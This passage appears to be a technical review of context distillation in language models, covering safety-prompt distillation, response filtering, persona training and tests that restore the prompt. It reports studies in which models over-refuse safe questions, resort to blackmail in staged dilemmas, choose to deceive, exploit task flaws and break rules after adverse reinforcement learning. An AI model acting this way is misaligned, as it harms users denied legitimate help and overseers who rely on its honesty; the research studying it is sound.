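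The documents were 100,000 to 484,000 tokens long and the teacher saw only short passages, so it almost never had two distant parts in context together, and its probabilities could not reflect how it would combine them. A trainer can use the instructions to elicit broader thinking, but only about the passage in the prompt. A trainer who splits a long constitution into sections and generates from one section at a time would have the same problem. The student would see many examples of each principle but few of how the teacher resolves a conflict between principles from different sections.

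### Prompts on both sides of a rule

Distilling a safety prompt only on harmful requests can cause false refusals, although *Llama 2* did this to prevent them. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. They added a refusal instruction to each harmful request, kept the responses that a classifier labelled as refusals, and trained the student on these without the instruction.

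On new requests for manipulation, the student's refusal rate rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Its rate of harmful responses on three general safety benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74% of 250 safe questions that merely sound dangerous, up from 2%. Because the safety benchmarks contained only harmful requests, the drop in harmful responses could reflect either broad transfer of harm avoidance from a narrow set of prompts or a general tendency to refuse.

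The remedy was to add harmless prompts, on which the student learned to match the probabilities the original model gives without an instruction to refuse. When López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's responses to these prompts with verified responses from the Qwen model itself, false refusals on the 250 questions fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also wrote pairs of prompts on the same topic, one asking for manipulation and the other for something legitimate. On 1,539 pairs from a separate source, adding such data reduced refusals of the legitimate requests from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The datasets compared also differed in other ways, so the exact size of each effect is uncertain.

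Kujanpää and colleagues likewise used the original model as the teacher on unrelated prompts, to protect the student's general ability. This makes sense when the context should have no effect on those prompts. If the context asks for candour, it could be a mistake, because the student would learn to answer ordinary questions without the candour the developer wants.

### How a filter changes the target

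Trainers usually draw more responses than they use. Suppose a trainer draws one response to each prompt, and a filter keeps response *y* to prompt *x* with probability $A(x,y)$. Let $a(x)$ be the average of $A(x,y)$ over the prompted teacher's responses, which is the share of them that the filter keeps. The data that remain then have the distribution

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{P_T(y\mid c,x)\,A(x,y)}{a(x)},\qquad q(x)\propto \mathcal{D}(x)\,a(x)$$

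A student trained on the remaining text has the lowest expected loss when it imitates *q* on each prompt. It therefore learns to imitate a version of the teacher that writes only what the filter accepts, instead of the prompted teacher itself. Logit matching largely avoids this change because its targets are still the teacher's probabilities.

*Distilled Self-Critique of LLMs with Synthetic Data* (2023) includes an ablation that shows how filtering samples changes the distillation target. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that criticised and revised its own responses to harmful requests, which raised its safety score from 0.16 to 0.72. A student trained on the teacher's unfiltered responses scored 0.65. Adding a step that used a safety classifier to accept or reject responses raised the student's score to 0.90, above the teacher's. The same classifier also produced the final scores,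 so some of the gain could come from the student learning to write responses that this classifier rates as safe.

*Llama 2* kept a response only if it outscored the original model's, so $A(x,y)$ is the probability that the original model's response to the same request scores lower than *y*. This pushes the student towards the responses that improve the score most and gives it little training on requests that the original model already handled well.

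That kind of filter can remove a bad side effect of a prompt, but a filter that checks only whether a trait is present can remove the link between the trait and the situations that call for it. Suppose the original model can answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Under the candour prompt, it expresses doubt on 10% of those and about 80% of the other 200, for about 240 doubtful answers in total. If the trainer keeps only these, the data will include 80 doubtful answers to questions the model can answer correctly. The student that best fits this data expresses doubt in every answer, whereas the teacher did so in 24% of its answers, mostly on questions it could not answer correctly. A better filter would keep confident answers to questions the model can answer and doubtful answers to the rest, but it needs some way to tell these questions apart.

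Filtering also shifts the mix of prompts toward easy ones. If half of the prompts are easy, with 95% of responses accepted, and half are hard, with 20% accepted, hard prompts make up only 17% of the filtered data. In the political experiment, López-Ávila and colleagues found that a single attempt left 8,009 prompts, or 19.9%, without an acceptable refusal. These may well be the prompts the student most needs to train on. Up to four rounds of retries, with increasingly strong instructions to refuse, reduced the number to 79.

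Retrying failed prompts restores the original mix of prompts, but the responses still don't follow the original teacher's distribution. With unchanged instructions they come from the filtered distribution *q*, and with stronger instructions the hard prompts have a different teacher from the easy ones. A trainer who wants to imitate one particular system prompt should therefore inspect the failures before retrying, because they may show that the system prompt does not produce the intended behaviour.

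### Filtering in OpenAI's safety training

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) applied context distillation to models that reason before answering, starting with o1. The developers began with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. They sorted safety-related prompts into categories and put the rules for the relevant category into the system prompt. The model then reasoned about the rules and answered. The developers filtered the results using scores from a reward model that was given the rules. They then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on both the reasoning and the answers. Afterward, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

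This is training on sampled text, with a context that varies by category. Because the reasoning refers to the rules, the student can learn their content as well as how the teacher applies them. The student also has to work out which rules apply, because its prompt doesn't include the category used to choose the teacher's rules. OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other companies' models at both resisting attempts to extract harmful answers and avoiding refusals of harmless requests. The comparison covers the whole training process and different base models, so it provides little evidence about the value of the filter or the prompts.

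*STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the recipe, started with 41,000 combinations of an instruction, a safety category and a written policy, and gave them to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The final training set had only about 1,000 examples, and its design principles included diversity and strict filtering. The choice of which prompts to keep is especially important with such a small set.

OpenAI later changed the context. In deliberative alignment, the added instructions were to decide whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used for GPT-5, which adds a third choice, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail. A judge with access to the rules still removed examples with unsafe answers. In a controlled comparison, the new training made answers to ambiguous requests safer and made safe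 answers to malicious requests considerably more helpful. The rewards in reinforcement learning changed at the same time, so the new context may explain only part of the improvement. A filter can only choose among responses that the teacher produces, so filtering could not have had the same effect if the old teacher seldom wrote partial answers.

### Advice about ethical dilemmas

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* separates the effect of a filter from the effect of a context. Its tests are staged dilemmas in which the model has a strong goal and an opportunity to pursue it by unethical means, such as blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different responses to them. They also built a dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice.

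| Training data | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Staged dilemmas, filter only | 15% |
| Staged dilemmas, extra instructions and filter | About 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users, full procedure | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice to users, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

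The filter removed every response in which the assistant took the unethical option. It left about 10,000 examples of good conduct in situations similar to those in the tests, but misaligned behaviour fell by only a third. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used in reinforcement learning was even less effective.

The formula for *q* suggests one reason. If a filter either keeps or rejects each response, the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the original one is $-\log a(x)$. If the original model behaves badly in 22% of the training scenarios too, the filter keeps 78%, and the divergence is only 0.25 nats per response. The transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so most of the training text was what the student would have written anyway, and the average signal per token was tiny compared with the noise in training on sampled text.

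Extra instructions changed the responses much more. The best set told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. Responses written under these instructions included more reasoning about ethics, whereas the original model often avoided the unethical option without discussing it. Results were similar when the researchers reduced every dataset to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. The researchers used these same tests to choose the best instructions, which probably makes the 3% slightly too favorable.

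For the advice dataset, a model used Anthropic's constitution to generate principles, then scenarios, then a system prompt and user message for each scenario. It then rewrote the prompts to make them more realistic. Claude answered them with relevant parts of the constitution in its system prompt. A new instance of Claude read each exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to follow that section more closely. The student trained on the final answers without the added instructions.

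The stage in which Claude answers with the constitution in its prompt is ordinary context distillation by training on sampled text. The rewriting stage fits the definition more loosely, because the teacher's prompt also contains a draft answer and a request to improve it. The student learns to produce the improved answer without any of this context, so it imitates revised answers rather than the answers Claude gives with just the constitution in its prompt.

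In the ablation in the last row, which left out rewriting, the advice data lowered misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 19%. Staged dilemmas with ordinary context distillation had reached about 3%, though with around ten times as many tokens. So the advice prompts were not enough by themselves, and the full procedure depended on the rewritten answers. The ablation does not show whether rewriting helped by making the advice more ethical, by explaining its reasons better, or simply by making it differ more from what the student would have written.

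The full advice dataset still has a clear advantage, since its 3 million tokens did as well on the tests as 85 million tokens of staged dilemmas, and better on the broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on staged dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved much more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence. A direct test of the prompts would apply the same rewriting to the staged dilemmas, use equal amounts of data and compare the two students on the broader audit.

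## Tests of finished students in new settings and with the prompt restored

One way to test whether a student has absorbed a prompt is to restore the prompt. In *When Context Returns*, Wang and colleagues did this after on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and many students did worse with the prompt than without it. The study covered 14 configurations: four models each for medical questions and detecting offensive text, two students each for the games Sokoban and FrozenLake, and two models for maths.

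Besides accuracy, the researchers measured a harm rate:

$$\text{harm}=P(\text{wrong with the context}\mid\text{right without it})$$

On the medical questions, a distilled Llama-3.2-3B scored 74.8% without its system prompt and 65.3% with it, and answered 63.1% correctly in both conditions. Restoring the prompt made correct answers wrong on 11.7% of the questions and wrong answers correct on only 2.2%. The harm rate, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, was about 16%. This rate can be substantial even when the prompt helps overall. For Qwen2.5-7B on the same task, the prompt overturned correct answers on 7.0% of the questions and fixed wrong ones on 11.9%, so accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the harm rate was still 11.8%.

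Wang and colleagues sort the 14 configurations into three regimes. In eight, restoring the context lowered accuracy and the harm rate was high. In a second group the context still helped, which suggests that the student had absorbed only part of it. In the rest it made little difference. Some of the drops in the first group were small. Averaged over the last three checkpoints, accuracy fell by more than a point in seven configurations, by 9 to 18 points in four of them and by about 1 or 2 points in the other three.

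### Why the usual loss allows this

The usual reverse-KL loss, $L_{\text{distil}}$, leaves out the student's behaviour *with* the context, $P_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)$, so it can reach zero whatever that behaviour is. But the student uses the same weights with and without the context, so training changes its behaviour with the context as a side effect.

In the railway example, the candour prompt raised the odds of opening with "I" rather than "The" by a factor of about 38, from 1:16 to 2.4:1. A perfectly distilled student has odds of 2.4:1 without the prompt. If the prompt still multiplies the odds by 38, restoring it gives 92:1, and the student will express doubt about nearly everything even though its training loss is zero.

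The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, No-Context Anchoring, adds a second term:

$$L=L_{\text{distil}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)]\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid c,x)\big)\big]$$

Here sg (stop-gradient) means that training treats the student's output without the context as a fixed target. The new term pulls the student's output with the context towards that target. It reuses responses the student has already generated, so it adds one forward pass per step. The weight β was 0.5 in most runs.

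| Task and student | Original model, with context | Usual loss: without → with | Harm | Anchoring: without → with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2% | 74.8 → 65.3% | 15.7% | 74.7 → 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Offensive text, Qwen3-8B | 79.9% | 78.5 → 78.2% | 5.5% | 79.2 → 78.9% | 3.3% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | 51.8 → 40.6% | 22.1% | 51.3 → 50.5% | 8.1% |
| FrozenLake, Qwen3-4B | 75.8% | 63.8 → 52.6% | 41.2% | 69.5 → 65.4% | 19.7% |
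| FrozenLake, Qwen3-1.7B with a 4B teacher | 10.9% | 73.4 → 86.5% | 5.6% | 74.5 → 70.1% | 13.3% |

(Accuracy or win rate. "Original model" is the student before distillation.)

Anchoring reduced the harm rate in 12 of the 14 configurations. The average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points, but a few large reductions account for much of that, and the median was about 4 points. Accuracy without the context usually stayed the same or rose slightly. Each configuration had only one training run.

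A more obvious fix is to add a loss term that trains the student to match the teacher with the context as well as without it. In the one configuration where Wang and colleagues tried this, accuracy with the context dropped to about 66% by the tenth step before recovering. The drop is surprising because a student that starts as a copy of its teacher has zero loss on the added term at the first step. The direction of the KL also mattered. With reverse KL in the added term, accuracy fell after about 30 steps and ended below that of the usual loss.

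### How much of the harm comes from the context

Some answers change for reasons unrelated to distillation. In the games and maths tests, the researchers sampled responses at random, so a second attempt could fail even with an identical prompt. A model that solved each problem 84% of the time would have a harm rate of 16% if compared with itself on the same prompts. The distilled Qwen3-1.7B had a harm rate of 15.9% on maths, while its accuracy with and without the context differed by 0.1 points.

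The medical and offensive-text tests avoid this problem because the model always chose its most likely token. But Wang and colleagues do not report harm rates for the original models, which would show how many answers a prompt overturns before distillation. A rough substitute is the result for Qwen3-8B on medical questions, where the "context" was only the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" and restoring it still produced a harm rate of 3.7%.

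The quality of the context also matters. The Sokoban context included a sequence of moves for one board, which is bad advice on most others. With that context, the original Qwen3-4B won 43.0% of games and the distilled student won 40.6%, so restoring it mostly cancelled the benefit of training. FrozenLake is stronger evidence that distillation did damage, since the same model's win rate with the context fell from 75.8% before distillation to 52.6% after it.

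### Whether a student should be indifferent to its prompt

A student can pass an invariance test by ignoring the context. An untrained model that ignored its system prompt would have a harm rate of zero despite having absorbed nothing. Xu and colleagues' internalisation ratio has the same weakness. Anchoring can even encourage a student to ignore the context. The smaller FrozenLake student still benefited from the context after ordinary distillation, but anchoring cut its win rate with the context from 86.5% to 70.1%.

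The hidden-state comparison leaves the same ambiguity. On 16 Sokoban boards, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B respond without the context, then ran that response through the model with and without the context and compared the activations at each layer. In the original model, the two sets of activations diverged from the middle layers onward. Ordinary distillation narrowed the gap, and anchoring raised the cosine similarity above about 0.997 at every layer. One would expect this result whether the model had absorbed the context or learned to disregard it. Comparing the student's activations without the context to the original model's activations with it would help distinguish these two explanations.

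Failing the test is also ambiguous. The student that hedges at 92 to 1 has learned to express doubt, and it fails because it applies the instruction again when the prompt repeats it. Something similar may have happened with Llama 2, whose developers distilled safety instructions into it. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill weeds. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original safety system prompt, which the developers later dropped, and 14% without it. However, a safety prompt also raised a Mistral model's refusals from 0.8% to 9.6%, so distillation may not explain the whole increase in Llama 2's.

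Over-application can matter even if the developer never restores the prompt, because users and other developers often write instructions that overlap with what a model has already learned. A model that over-reacts to "be careful" is hard to use. Another approach is to keep some training examples that include the context, as *Towards Effective Experiential Learning* (2026) does to preserve a model's ability to use the advice it has absorbed.

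Comparing the student with the prompted teacher under both conditions is more informative than comparing the student only with itself:

| Student without the context | Student with the context | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Like the teacher | Like the teacher | It absorbed the context and remains stable |
| Like the teacher | More extreme than the teacher | It absorbed the context and over-applies it |
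| Like the teacher | Erratic, or like the original model | Training disrupted its use of the context |
| Like the original model | Like the teacher | It absorbed little but can still follow the context |
| Like the original model | Like the original model | It absorbed little and ignores the context |

*Harness-Zero* (2026) uses the prompted model as a reference in this way for individual behaviours. Its context is a harness, meaning the tools, memory and written skills that surround an agent. The researchers wrote detectors for patterns such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. They kept only the tasks on which the original model showed a pattern with the full harness but not without it, so the student gets no credit for what the original model already did. The student reproduced the patterns 82.3% of the time, averaged over 28 patterns. The measure does not count cases where the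 student shows a pattern and the teacher would not, so a student that showed every pattern on every task would score perfectly.

### Character in an agent's emails

A study posted on LessWrong in May 2026 tested finished students in a setting unlike their training. It used ten of the personas that Maiya and colleagues had trained into Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. In the chat condition, each model answered 300 ordinary user prompts. In the agent condition, it received a long system prompt describing its tools and situation, worked through a task by making tool calls, and then sent an email. The study used the classifier from the original work to predict the persona from the chat reply or the body of the email.

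| Text and training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Chat replies, both training stages | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| Emails, both training stages | 0.29 to 0.55 |
| Emails, preference training only | 0.18 to 0.26 |
| Emails, original model | About chance (0.09) |

(Ranges across the three models. Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over personas, so each persona counts equally.)

The emails of fully trained models scored well above chance, so some of the character carried over. The self-reflection stage improved the score for all three models, as it had in conversation. The benefit of this stage, or of the extra training it involves, therefore extends to formats that were not in the training data.

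The drop from chat to email is harder to interpret. The classifier was trained on chat replies, so it may miss a persona that a human reader would recognise in an email. Work emails also leave less room for personality. A sarcastic assistant may be right to write a plain message to a customer, and a loving one has few ways to show affection when it confirms a meeting.

Experiments with prompted characters support this second explanation. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), models played users with assigned personalities in tasks such as booking a restaurant. Extraversion and several other traits were clear, but some were harder to show in short, goal-directed turns than in open-ended text. Calm and conscientious users were hard to distinguish from the model's default manner. The persona was in the prompt throughout, so the weak signal cannot be explained by the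 models failing to absorb it.

To test the role of the format in the email study, the researcher removed the agent-related parts of the system prompt and told the model to draft an email instead of sending one. Most of the gap came from the agent setting and a smaller part from the email itself, which counts against the idea that emails have no room for character. But the agent setting adds several things at once, including a long system prompt, a task that demands attention and a required output format. A system prompt alone might matter a good deal, given how much changing one line reduced the preference for wolves in Nief and colleagues' students.

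The missing control is the original model with the persona's constitution in its prompt, writing emails in the same agent setting. If its emails also scored around 0.4, the students would have lost nothing that the prompt could provide. If they scored 0.9, the students' disposition would depend heavily on the chat setting.

Giving the agent a figure it cannot verify and checking whether it says so in the email would test a trait such as candour better than judging the email's tone. Every agent that includes the figure has the same opportunity to be candid, whatever its style.

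### What Personascope measures beyond style

In *Personascope* (2026), Berczi, Kim and colleagues measure a persona's identity separately from its effect on behaviour. Their test suite has 30 items, scored by a language model. Persona-adoption depth combines five measures of identity, such as whether the model claims to be the character and keeps doing so when asked to step out of the role. Value drift combines six measures, mostly of whether the model becomes more willing to help with harmful requests or give misaligned answers. Both scores run from 0 to 1.

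They made GPT-4.1 adopt the character of Lord Voldemort in several ways:

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning tied to special tags, with the tags present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| System prompt with only "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

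The first four versions all introduced themselves as Voldemort. Asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with biographical examples refused, while the one with the full system prompt suggested turning the public against them. Without the instruction to answer in character (last row), the model still adopted the identity but showed less than a third of the value drift. The students that learned the name EdgeRunner could likewise have adopted an identity with little change in values.

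The prompted model scored higher than the fine-tuned one on both measures, which seems to conflict with Maiya and colleagues' finding that prompted personas break easily and trained ones do not. One reader of the Personascope results raised this objection and suggested that larger models may follow system prompts better. The training also differed, since Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned on a narrow set of facts about the character, whereas Maiya and colleagues used preference training and self-reflection. In addition, the strong system prompt told the model to stay in character. The result provides the scores that a student distilled from that prompt should reach, but it does not show that distillation loses part of a persona, because the fine-tuned model was not trained to imitate the prompted one.

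However, prompting is not always a strong reference. With a system prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached an adoption depth of 0.96 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.35, so a Claude teacher would have given its student much less of the character to learn.

Value drift also has limited use for benign contexts because it measures only movement towards harm. A model that thoroughly adopted the persona of Marie Curie showed almost none. A student distilled from a good constitution would likewise score near zero whether or not it had learned anything. The wording of the questions also affects the results. When the researchers replaced leading questions with open ones, the rate at which the Voldemort persona justified implausible knowledge in character fell from 0.94 to 0.55.

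The team's follow-up, *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, shows why a test that restores a prompt needs control prompts. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model suspected of having trained on Claude's text, chose to deceive in 63–69% of trials with an empty system prompt and 22% when told that it was Claude. This drop does not by itself show a hidden Claude persona, because other assistant identities, including a generic helpful assistant, lowered the rate to 20–40%, and a prompt containing only the date lowered it to 43%. The Claude label did change GLM's style, sometimes exaggerating Claude's. The phrase "I appreciate" appeared in 61% of its responses, compared with 1% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

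### Looking inside the model

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether adopting a persona changes what a model internally treats as true. They used 15 historical personas and false statements that each would have believed. Darwin, for example, would have believed that an aether carries light. A truth probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, scored each statement on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. They also had the model assert a statement and then challenged it, and separately asked it questions whose answers depended on the statement.

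| Training (Llama 3.3 70B) | Rise in truth score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The last row uses different false claims, with the truth score measured on those that deny or endorse historical evils.)

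The fine-tuned models identified as their characters 98% of the time, but usually backed down when challenged. Sturgeon and colleagues found that system prompts also changed what the model said without much changing its truth scores. A student that faithfully imitates a model prompted to play Darwin should therefore not come to represent the aether as real. If the student's truth score rises more than the prompted teacher's, the student has acquired something that the prompt did not induce.

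Their tests of trained personas kept the persona's system prompt in place, so the results describe students with the prompt restored. Repeating the tests without the prompt would show how much of the persona comes from the weights alone. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds, and its scores only weakly predicted which individual claims a model would defend.

Other internal measures already use the prompted teacher as the reference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* compares the average change in each student's activations with the change that different teachers' prompts cause in the original model. After centring, students' changes resembled those caused by their own teacher's prompt (cosine 0.31) more than those caused by the other two prompts in the same category (−0.15). Blank and colleagues also removed and added such vectors, because resemblance alone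 does not show that the change drives behaviour.

### What a decisive test would combine

A test for the candour prompt would start by comparing the original model and the student, each with and without the prompt. An unrelated prompt of similar length would control for the effect of having any system prompt.

The test inputs would come from formats absent from training, such as spreadsheets and emails sent by an agent. They should include questions that the model can answer confidently, to detect a student that doubts everything. Suppose the original model flags an unverifiable figure in 10% of emails, the teacher in 50% and the student in 42%. The student has acquired 80% of the prompt's effect on emails, even if 42% is far below a rate of 90% in chat.

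The next test would put the student under conversational pressure. Besides insistent users, it could include users who are emotionally vulnerable or who ask the model to reflect on its own processes, since models tend to drift from their usual persona in these conversations (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). The prompted teacher should face the same pressure, for comparison. Further training can be a harsher test. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers gave character-trained models reinforcement learning that rewarded the opposite behaviour. Afterwards, these models still exploited flaws in their tasks less often than a model without character training, but they did learn to break their rules and produced more motivated reasoning when answering harmful requests.

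Finally, the researchers would measure how the prompt changes the original model's activations on these inputs and whether distillation changed the student's activations in the same way. If a shared internal tendency is responsible for the student's candour, removing that change from the student should reduce candour across formats. If candour disappears in chat but survives in spreadsheets, the student has probably learned separate habits. Running the whole test on several students that differ only in their loss, or only in who wrote their training text, would show whether those choices affect the result.
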